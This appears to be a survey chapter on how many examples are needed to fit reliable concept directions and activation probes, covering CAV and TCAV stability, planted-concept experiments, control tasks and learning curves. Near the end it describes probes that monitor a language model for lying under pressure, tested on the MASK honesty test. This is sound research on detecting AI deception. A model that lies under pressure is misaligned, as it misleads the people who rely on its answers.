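The second row shows the limit of cheap negatives. They reduce V/n₋ to almost nothing but leave V/n₊ as it was. In this formula, an unlimited supply of negatives is worth exactly as much as doubling both halves of a balanced set. (The section on learning curves describes an experiment that adds negatives to a few positives.)

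Matching reduces the error differently. The two members of a pair share a topic, style and length, so their deviations from their class means are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the expected squared error for n pairs is 2V(1 − ρ)/n. When ρ is 0.9, twenty texts in matched pairs give the same expected error as two hundred unrelated texts. When ρ is 0.5, they match only forty, so the benefit depends heavily on how similar the paired texts are.

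Without matching, high precision requires many examples. The formula gives about 213 per class for a cosine of 0.9 and about 2,460 per class for 0.99.

We can also estimate the cosine from our own data. On average, the squared length of ŵ exceeds the true squared length, D, by the expected squared error. In the first row, we would measure a squared length of about 24, compute an error of 20 from the spread within the groups, and conclude that D is about 4. This estimate is rough with only twenty examples, but we can still use it to detect when most of a direction is noise.

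### Why a rough direction can still detect the concept

A cosine of 0.41 means an angle of 66 degrees, which sounds useless. Whether it is depends on how many directions share the variance. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and the same total variance of 100 is spread evenly over some number of directions, including the concept's own. The AUROC formula from the previous section then gives:

| Directions that share the variance | AUROC, 10 + 10 examples | AUROC, 100 + 100 examples | AUROC, true direction |
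|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 4,096 | 0.9999 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

The cosine in the second column is 0.41 in every row. In the bottom row, the variance in each direction is so small that scores within a group barely differ, and even a small component along δ separates the groups. The same estimate would be a poor steering vector, because adding ŵ to the activations would move them by the concept's shift, of length 2, plus a random vector of length 4.5. A set of examples can therefore be large enough for reading a concept but too small for steering it.

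Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed this idea into a theory of learning from a few examples, for brains as well as artificial networks. Their learner averages m examples of concept a and m examples of concept b, and assigns a new input to the nearer average. This is the difference of means with a threshold at the midpoint. The predicted error on inputs of concept a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are

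SNR = ½ × (S + B/m) / √(1/(Km) + O_b/m + O_a)

- S is the signal, the squared distance between the centres of the two concepts divided by the squared spread of a's examples. In the notation above it is D/V.
- B is the bias, the squared spread of b divided by that of a, minus 1. It is zero when the two concepts are equally varied.
- K is the dimension, which counts how many directions share a's variance. If Rᵢ is the spread along direction i, K = (ΣRᵢ²)² / ΣRᵢ⁴. This equals 1 if all the variance lies along one line, and d if it is equal in all d directions.
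- O_a and O_b are the signal-noise overlaps, which measure how much the examples of each concept vary along the line that joins the two centres.

Without bias or overlap, the ratio is ½ × S × √(mK), so doubling the dimension helps as much as doubling the number of examples. Dimension helps because the learner compares a new input with averages that contain the quirks of a few training examples. A new input often shares some of those quirks by chance when variation is confined to a few directions, but with many directions the quirks of different examples are nearly perpendicular and have little effect on the comparison.

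This is only true if the total variance stays fixed as it spreads over more directions. Adding activations that contain only noise increases V and makes learning harder. Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that more dimensions do make learning harder. They prove that for weakly separated classes, any method's error can exceed the best possible error by at least a constant times √(k/n), where n is the number of examples and k is the number of dimensions in which they vary. The two results are compatible because Hai and Li measure the distance between the classes in standard deviations along the best direction. With D and V fixed, that distance grows as the variance spreads out, which is the benefit that Sorscher and colleagues describe.

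Overlap sets a minimum error that more examples cannot reduce. As m grows, every term divided by m vanishes and the ratio approaches ½ × S / √O_a. Suppose S is 0.5, K is 35 and there is no bias. Without overlap, the error is about 7% with one example of each concept and less than 0.1% with five. With an overlap of 0.01 for both concepts, the error is 13% with one example and 3% with five, and it never falls below 0.6%. Overlap also limited the difference of means in the two-activation network of the previous section. A filter can avoid this limit, given enough examples. In the image networks that Sorscher and colleagues tested, an SVM did no better than the difference of means up to about eight examples per concept, but did better with more.

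Bias affects the threshold. If one concept is more varied than the other, the average of a few of its examples is further from its true centre, and the learner wrongly assigns many inputs from the varied concept to the more compact one. With one training picture of each flower, a network recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. A monitor fitted to ten similar urgent messages and ten random ones would tend to flag too many random messages for the same reason. The ranking of the messages would be no worse, so a better threshold would correct the error.

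### Testing the theory on new concepts

Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to classify 1,000 kinds of object and chose 1,000 other kinds absent from its training, such as coatis and numbats. They recorded the 2,048 activations of the last hidden layer for 500 pictures of each new kind and tested every pair of new kinds. The average accuracy was 92.0% with one training picture of each kind and 98.6% with five. With five pictures, an untrained copy of the network reached only 56%, and raw pixels gave 66%. The high accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the earlier training. Networks trained without object labels also did well.

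The formula closely predicted the errors of individual pairs. The effective dimension was only about 35, far below the number of activations. The researchers also tested learning without pictures of the new concepts. They used the 1,000 familiar concepts to learn a mapping from word embeddings to picture activations, then used it to predict each new concept's average activations from its name. This gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly more than one labelled picture gave.

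These results are encouraging but come from an easy version of the problem. Two kinds of object usually differ in many ways, and each forms a natural class, whereas "urgent" and "not urgent" texts can be alike in almost every other way. The classes in each pair were also balanced, unlike those in the messages a monitor sees.

St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that the theory's formula accurately predicted five-example errors from human brain scans. They also found that brain areas or network layers with more signal tended to have lower dimension, so the layer with the widest gap between classes is not necessarily the one that needs the fewest examples. Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the analysis to the 8-billion-parameter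 Llama 3 and an OpenAI embedding model. They report geometric properties, and changes in them from layer to layer, that are unique to language models, so the accuracy figures for pictures may not carry over to text.

### Stable directions can be wrong

The TCAV procedure refits each CAV against fresh random negatives, so the score can change from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how many random negatives make the results repeatable. They hold the positives fixed and let the number of negatives, N, grow. This matches common practice, since random pictures are easy to get but labelled positives are scarce. A typical concept in one widely used image collection has about 50.

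The paper's main theorem covers logistic regression with an L2 penalty. As the number of negatives N grows, the variance of the CAV, summed over all the activations, falls as 1/N. The theorem assumes that the random examples surround the average positive in every direction and have few extreme values, that the CAV converges to a limit, and that the classifier's intercept meets a similar condition. For the difference of means, the result follows directly from the cosine formula, where the V/n₋ term is the variance due to the negatives.

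Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of negatives, N, from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each size, each with newly drawn negatives. They used image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census records, two language models that read film reviews, and two models that combine images and text. They conclude that the 1/N rate holds approximately everywhere, but it fits some methods better than others. At an exact 1/N rate, the variance would fall by a factor of 30 between 10 and 300 negatives. According to their fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50, it fell by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for a linear SVM, the default in the original TCAV software. The SVM's training is itself random, and more negatives may not reduce the variance this adds.

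In most settings, the variance of TCAV scores fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, although the CAVs kept getting more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose derivatives along the limiting CAV are zero. Tiny errors in the fitted CAV make these derivatives positive in some runs and negative in others, and the TCAV score depends only on the sign. Shrinking the errors doesn't help, because the signs of these derivatives stay just as random. The flips don't average out across inputs either, since all the inputs depend on the same CAV and can flip together. For example, if 60% of zebra pictures have clearly positive derivatives and another 20% are borderline and flip together, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 however many negatives we use.

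The plateau is not inevitable, because the sign of a small but nonzero derivative eventually settles as examples are added. At one layer of a film-review model, the fitted curve for the standard deviation of the TCAV score levelled off at about 0.15 with logistic regression, but close to zero with the difference of means.

For a stable direction, as in steering, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many negatives as the budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the negatives among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. However, each run then has fewer negatives and a noisier CAV, which makes the signs more random and pulls the average toward 0.5. Averaging the derivatives themselves would avoid the problem with signs, and their variance does fall as 1/N.

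The direction can still be wrong, because every run in the main analysis uses the same positives and so shares whatever error they contain. In the earlier illustration, two directions estimated from the same 10 positives and different sets of 1,000 negatives have a cosine of 0.99 with each other but only 0.53 with the true direction, an error of 58 degrees. Comparing the runs would not reveal this error.

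In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of positive examples by sampling from a larger pool and find that more positives also make the CAV more stable. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### When a failed probe means something

A small sample can also miss a concept that is present. Hai and Li study this problem in audits that look for gender and other demographic information in language models. Auditors usually test with matched pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and probes reached an AUROC of about 1 on these pairs. But many sentences in ordinary text contain no demographic marker. If 70% of sentences lack one, the best possible AUROC is 0.755, even when the marked sentences are perfectly separable, because the rest can only be guessed. Matched pairs are therefore efficient for estimating a direction, but testing on them can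 overstate how well it works on ordinary text.

Hai and Li also derive the smallest share of marked sentences that an audit can reliably detect. For classes that are not far apart, it is approximately

α* = 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of examples and s is the separation between the classes in standard deviations. The constants z₁ and z₂ set the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses, and add up to about 2.5 for the usual choices of 5% and 20%. With a separation of 1, the audit needs about 26 examples if every sentence is marked, 290 if three in ten are, and 2,600 if one in ten is. With fewer examples, a score near 0.5 doesn't show that the concept is absent. The calculation assumes the best possible direction, so the audit would need more examples if the direction were fitted to only a few.

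### What a good contrast is worth

The cosine formula treats a matched pair as two correlated samples, but learning theorists have also studied contrasts that an informed helper picks deliberately. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the learner chooses an input and receives its label and a second input with the opposite label. Suppose the task is to find a threshold between 0 and 1. With labels alone, the learner halves the interval at each step, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the required precision. If the helper returns the closest input with the opposite label, one question is enough, because that input lies on the threshold. For a box in k dimensions, two questions are enough.

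The gain from contrasts depends on the rule for choosing them and on whether the learner knows that rule. If the helper may return any example with the opposite label within a chosen distance, finding a threshold takes about as many questions as with labels alone.

*Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) allows the contrasting example to differ from the closest point across the boundary, with a smaller error allowed when the original input is nearer the boundary. For a flat boundary through the origin, one well-chosen query is enough in any number of dimensions, because the line from an input to its closest opposite is perpendicular to the boundary, so a single difference vector gives nearly the whole direction. When the inputs are random, the number of pairs needed still does not depend on the dimension, provided the error shrinks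 at least as fast as the square of the distance to the boundary. Standard guarantees for ordinary labelled examples drawn at random require a number of examples proportional to the dimension.

This supports making the smallest edit that changes the label, but the theorems assume that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly and that each contrasting example is nearly the closest one with the opposite label in the space where learning takes place. A person writing pairs can't guarantee these conditions. For example, a nurse who rewrites an urgent query as a calm one makes a small change to the text, but the resulting change in the activations may be neither small nor perpendicular to the boundary.

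## Experiments where the true concept is known

Nobody knows the true direction for a concept like urgency, so it is hard to tell how close a fitted direction comes to it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a concept that they can add to an input themselves, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph. Running the network on the photograph with and without the timestamp shows how the concept changes the activations. Experimenters can also train the network on data in which timestamps predict the label, which makes the network more likely to use them.

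### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the paper that introduced CAVs. They wrote a caption in each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different chance that a random word would replace the correct caption. A network can classify the pictures from the captions alone if they are always right, but it has to use the rest of the picture if they are often wrong.

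Kim and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it used the picture or the caption. They also fitted one CAV to pictures of each class and another to captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and computed TCAV scores for both. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the picture concept were high whatever the share of wrong captions. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 crowd workers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

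The experiment supports TCAV, but it is a loose test. Accuracy without captions measures how well a network performs when the caption is missing, which is not quite the same as how much it relies on the caption when there is one. The test also checks only whether TCAV scores rank two concepts correctly, and they could still do so if the CAV were some way off the true direction.

### Timestamps, brightness and bird parts

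Pahde and colleagues compared the directions themselves with the truth. They planted concepts in three datasets:

- **Skin photographs:** 25,331 pictures of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures.
- **Hand radiographs:** 12,611 X-rays, which the network sorts into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- **Synthetic birds:** ten classes with 500 training pictures each. One part defines each class, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all the other parts are random.

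They trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 image classifiers on each dataset. For each test image, they made a version with the concept, x₊, and a version without it, x₋. For the birds, x₋ has a randomly chosen alternative in place of the defining part. The true direction for each image is the difference in activations, a(x₊) − a(x₋). They scored each fitted direction by its cosine similarity with each image's true direction, averaged over the images.

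The difference of means was closer to the true direction than an SVM in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on all three datasets, but the SVM had the higher AUROC. Logistic, ridge and lasso regression showed the same trade-off, as did the other two networks. The distinction between patterns and filters predicts this trade-off. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer.

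The comparison favours the difference of means because the average of the paired differences is also a difference of means, calculated on perfectly matched pairs. A filter would need some luck to come closer to it. A good estimate can also have a cosine below 1, since a timestamp may change the activations of a dark photograph differently from those of a bright one, and no single direction can match both. The effects on TCAV and on shortcuts are therefore more informative than the cosine.

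In the bird dataset, the defining part is the only reliable clue to the class, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues report this distance at the last convolutional layer. The difference of means reached the maximum distance, 0.5, on VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the filters' distances were smaller. In some pictures of birds with a defining wing, the SVM direction gave a positive derivative at the wing, but noise elsewhere made the total negative. However, scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a direction that pointed the wrong way for a whole class would also get the best possible result.

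### Removing a shortcut

A network that recognises melanoma by timestamps in the images has learned a shortcut. To remove it, Pahde and colleagues trained each network for ten more passes through the data with a penalty on the squared derivative of the output along the fitted direction. If the direction is right, this training stops the output from depending on the timestamp. They then added the planted concept to every test image and measured accuracy, with standard errors of about one percentage point.

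| Network and planted concept | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 63% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 48% | 61% |

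In the first row, the shortcut was a timestamp that appeared on only 1% of the melanoma pictures in training, but adding one to every test picture cut the accuracy of VGG-16 from 82% to 28%. Penalising the difference of means recovered most of the lost accuracy, while penalising a filter recovered little.

The difference of means did worse than three of the four filters on ResNet-18 with brightened radiographs, perhaps because other useful signals were correlated with brightness. On skin pictures without timestamps, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 84% to 76%, while the filters left it between 82% and 84%. Evidently, a direction that captures more of the shortcut can also contain more of the information needed for accurate predictions.

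The difference of means had a smaller advantage for real shortcuts. Some of the skin photographs contain band-aids, rulers or marks from a skin marker. Pahde and colleagues cut these out of real pictures and pasted them onto the test images. With pasted rulers, the difference of means raised the accuracy of VGG-16 from 72% to 79%, compared with 74% for the SVM and 77% for lasso and ridge regression. With skin markers, accuracy stayed at 75% for every method. With band-aids on EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means lowered accuracy from 82% to 79%. The automatic cutting and pasting made mistakes, so these results are less certain than those for planted concepts.

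### What else a CAV can contain

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used planted concepts in *Explaining Explainability* to study three ways a CAV can mislead. They generated a dataset called Elements, in which every picture contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". A network can recognise all the combinations only if it represents and uses the individual properties, and their network reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out pictures.

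The first problem is that CAVs from different layers are not equivalent. Let f be the computation that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. A CAV v₁ in the earlier layer and a CAV v₂ in the later one are consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

This is possible if f is linear. But most image networks also use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose v₁ raises one activation by 2. If the activation was 1, the output of the ReLU goes from 1 to 3, a rise of 2. If it was −1, the output goes from 0 to 1, a rise of 1. No single v₂ can match both rises. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, some error remained even when Nicolson and colleagues optimised v₂ to minimise it. The usual CAVs for stripes still did better than random ones.

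TCAV scores can therefore change from layer to layer. In Elements, crosses seemed to make the class "solid red squares" more likely at one layer and less likely at the next, even though the concept classifier was over 93% accurate at both. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards only at a late layer. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers. It would also be wise to report all the scores, because an analyst who sees them before choosing a layer can often choose one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

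The second problem is entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the cosine between the two CAVs was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosines, so a CAV for "red" also partly represents "not blue".

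In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for striped triangles, although the class does not depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score is misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This does not prove their conclusion, because every red object in that dataset is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes either. Testing the network on red squares, which it never saw in training, would help to show whether it uses red in this way. Their practical advice is sound in either case. They recommend computing the cosines between CAVs for related concepts, comparing them with what one would expect, and remembering that a high TCAV score may be due to a neighbouring concept.

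The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid that roughly follows the picture's layout, and a CAV has separate entries for each place in the grid. When all the positive examples had stripes on the left, the CAV had large entries on the left and entries near zero on the right. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by mapping the length of the vector formed by the CAV's entries at each place. When the concept could appear anywhere in the examples, the map averaged over many CAVs was even, but the maps for single CAVs could still be uneven. Small sets are especially prone to this problem, since thirty pictures from a search engine may well all show the object in the centre.

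Position is part of some concepts, and a spatial map of a CAV's entries can show whether the CAV reflects this. In photographs of skin, a CAV for "dark corners" should have its largest entries at the corners, while the largest entries of a CAV for "ruler" should not be concentrated in any particular place.

### The same concept from two collections

One can fit a real concept twice and compare the resulting directions, since there is no true direction to compare them with. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, did this for a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They used logistic regression to fit CAVs for 32 concepts, such as "sofa" and "sky", once on each of two labelled photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

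The CAVs detected their concepts well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the mean cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was only 0.087. The two "sofa" directions, for example, had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 and a cosine of −0.01. Even the most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a cosine of only 0.27. The layer has 512 activations, and random vectors in 512 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the average agreement was only slightly better than chance.

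A lack of examples does not explain this, because the collections contain 19,733 and 10,103 pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but in only 0.5% of those from ADE20k. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, and ADE20k's show the whole room. Since logistic regression produces filters, which also adapt to whatever else varies in a collection, two differences of means might have agreed better. (CAVs from different hospitals raise the same question, which a later section takes up.)

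The choice of dataset also changed the explanations. A simpler method predicts the network's output from the labelled contents of each picture. Its main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data and suggest a way to check the resemblance. They replaced the network's last layer and trained the new one to reproduce the network's own predictions on each image dataset. The new layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is probably closer to the training data. The check needs no human labels, but it needs many images.

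### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task described earlier, in which a second probe must memorise a random label for each word. They used it to test probes that predict a word's part-of-speech tag from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random labels.

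| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it can memorise almost everything. The last row comes from a network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors. Its accuracy is almost as high as that of the trained layers, but its lower selectivity suggests that its probe depends more on recognising individual words.

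A control task is useful for a small contrastive set only if the training and test examples share something that the probe could memorise. If both contain queries about the same ten topics, we can give each topic a random label, so that every query about chemotherapy counts as "urgent" and every query about parking as "calm", and fit a new probe to these labels. If the new probe does well on the test queries, then topic is easy to read from the activations and could have produced the real probe's score, unless each topic has equal numbers of urgent and calm queries. If the training and test topics don't overlap, the new probe will score at chance and the control adds little. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, probably because memorising thousands of words takes more examples than learning a rule.

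Controls can also test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help the model when experimenters copy it into a direct answer. Early states help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detected more than position.

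*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on random tags may not come from the probe itself. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74% on random tags and so would have looked the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations contain each word's identity, which is most of what the control task requires. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing similar probes than for proving that a network represents a concept. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises complicated probes as well as inaccurate ones.

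### Random directions

Another possibility is that almost any vector would have given the same result. Researchers test this with two baselines. The first is a random direction, a vector of random numbers scaled to the same length as the concept direction. The second is a random CAV, which they fit in the usual way but with random pictures as both positives and negatives. The random CAV is often the stricter test because it includes any effects the fitting procedure produces whichever pictures it is given.

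Suppose a CAV for stripes has a TCAV score of 0.8 for zebras. Stripes probably matter if random CAVs average 0.5, but the score is not evidence about stripes if random CAVs also average 0.8. Kim and colleagues compare the score with a fixed value of 0.5, whereas Nicolson and colleagues compare it with the scores of random CAVs, usually from 30 fits per concept. The random average is often close to 0.5, but measuring it avoids having to assume so.

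A baseline would also help interpret one of the bird results. On ResNet-18, every method that Pahde and colleagues tried got a perfect TCAV result, including the filters that failed on the other two networks. They point out that the sensitivity was spread over the whole picture instead of concentrated in the relevant part. The network's architecture may be a simpler explanation. Only averaging and a linear layer follow the last block of a ResNet-18. If the activations came from the end of that block, the derivative along any given direction would be the same for every picture, so the TCAV score would have to be 0 or 1. A random direction would then have got a perfect result too. Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers for this reason.

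Neither baseline detects a confound. If all the pictures of stripes also show grass, the CAV may represent grass, and it can still beat every random direction because grass affects the network's score for "zebra".

### Why success with a timestamp may not carry over

A timestamp is an unusually easy concept. It is either there or not, it looks much the same each time, and we can add it without altering the rest of the image. Urgency is harder because adding it to a patient's query changes what the query reports. One nurse might make a symptom more severe and another might make it more recent. These edits would change the activations differently, and we would have no more reason to call one difference the true direction of urgency than the other.

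Even a planted concept's "true" direction can depend on what the concept is contrasted with. In the bird experiment, the true direction of a yellow beak is the difference between that beak and whichever beak replaces it, so a different set of replacements would change the direction.

Pahde and colleagues also trained their networks on the planted concepts, which made the networks likely to represent them. Someone with forty queries that experts have labelled for urgency does not know whether the network represents urgency at all. Failure on planted data is therefore more informative than success. A procedure that cannot recover a timestamp the network relies on is unlikely to recover a subtler concept, but one that can may still fail on urgency.

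## How detection improves as examples are added

The formulas in the theory section depend on quantities that are unknown for a new concept, such as how much the two classes overlap. The alternative is to fit a probe to 10 examples, then 20, 40 and so on, and measure how well each probe detects the concept in new inputs. A plot of the results against the number of training examples is called a learning curve.

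### How to read a learning curve

A probe fitted to ten examples may do unusually well or badly because of which ten were chosen. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, therefore define a learning curve as the average performance over many random training sets of each size. They suggest plotting size on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, because a linear axis can hide small gains.

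The variation in probe performance between training sets matters as much as the average to someone who has only one set. Suppose probes fitted to ten examples have an average AUROC of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Eight random sets are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.02. But roughly one set in six will produce a probe below 0.80, and someone with only ten examples can't tell from them whether theirs is one of those sets.

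Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, describes the average curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is where the curve starts, and U is the value it approaches as n grows. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that gives half of the improvement from L to U, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If L is 0.5, U is 0.9, m is 20 and k is 1, the AUROC is 0.70 with 20 examples, 0.82 with 80 and 0.86 with 180. Reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times the half-gain size when k is 1 and three times when k is 2, so 20 examples may not be enough even when the half-gain size is 20.

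Checkervarty also reports a saturation point, the smallest labelled set size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 AUROC. AUROC can level off early at a low value, for instance when the examples are confounded.

Curves for different methods can also cross, so one method may be better with 20 examples and another with 500. Viering and Loog warn that a single summary number hides this.

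Some learning curves get worse as examples are added. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) fitted many standard classifiers to 265 datasets, mostly tables of ordinary measurements rather than network activations. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or improved in a sudden late jump. The figure was 5.3% for logistic regression, 5.7% for linear SVMs, 7.9% for the nearest-centroid classifier (the difference of means with a threshold at the midpoint) and 37.7% for LDA. LDA's error can peak when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, where its estimate of the covariance is least stable. With 4,096 activations, a small contrastive set has far too few examples to reach that peak, but if the activations are first compressed to 50 dimensions, the peak could occur at 50 examples.

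### Choosing a method with very few examples

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder reduces the number of examples a probe needs. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. If one of these features already corresponds to the concept, a few examples might be enough to find it. The researchers fitted probes to activations from a middle layer of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The probes covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam, front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences, with 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.

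Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best AUROC on held-out training data, and uses it on new inputs. They did this first with five standard methods, including logistic regression, and then with the autoencoder probes added. Adding them made no meaningful difference on average at any training set size, and a repeat on Llama 3.1 gave the same result.

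It is also hard to choose a method from the data when there are few examples. With up to three examples, the researchers had to choose settings by their performance on the training examples. With 4 to 12, they held out two at a time, one positive and one negative, and an AUROC computed from such a pair can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Most methods had a perfect score at these sizes, so the score could not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

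In the same paper, Kantamneni and colleagues tested two other common problems. They imitated unbalanced sets by varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and careless labelling by flipping up to half of the training labels. In the labelling test, they compared logistic regression with a single autoencoder probe. The autoencoder did not help on average with either problem, and it did worse as the labels got noisier. Label errors also occur in real datasets. In one widely used set of sentences marked as grammatical or not, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels.

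### A few positives and many negatives

Someone who monitors an AI model for dishonesty may have thousands of ordinary replies (negatives) but only three confirmed lies (positives). In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra negatives are useful. They compared balanced sets, with as many negatives as positives, with sets that contained the same positives and every available negative.

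The first task was to detect spam in the Enron collection of office emails, using layer 20 of Gemma 2. The second used MASK, a test of honesty, and layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. MASK first uses neutral questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, to establish what a model believes. It then adds pressure to give a false answer, for example from a boss who insists the answer is 1905. The spam task had 1,750 negative examples and the honesty task had 340.

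Tyagi and Heimersheim tested 13 probes. Twelve combined one of three types (a linear probe, a sparse-autoencoder probe or a comparison of each text with the two class averages) with one of four ways of merging a text's tokens into one vector. The thirteenth learned which tokens to weight. They repeated everything with ten random selections of examples and fixed the settings in advance. For the linear and autoencoder probes, they also weighted the training loss so that the more numerous negatives did not dominate it.

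The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall here is the share of positives a probe detects at the threshold that flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
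| Text messages (trained on emails) | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With at most ten positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data. With 50 or more positives, they barely improved AUROC. The cosine formula gives a reason to expect modest gains, because even unlimited negatives don't reduce the error due to the positives.

The last row gives the results when Tyagi and Heimersheim used the email probes to find spam in text messages. With few positives, AUROC rose slightly but recall fell, and with more positives both got worse. This may be because all 1,750 negatives were office emails, so the probes learned in more detail how spam differs from office email, which helps only a little with text messages. A monitor's negatives should therefore come from the kind of traffic it will be used on.

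The experiment was easier than real monitoring in two ways. First, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted, and only lies about facts that Llama knew. This filtering makes sense for an honesty probe, which should detect lying rather than ignorance, but a spam filter also has to handle emails that confuse the model. Second, the five best probes were those that scored highest on the test data, and someone with only three positive examples could not identify them in advance. The researchers also note that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, that they used one layer per model, and that success on spam does not guarantee success on complex misbehaviour.

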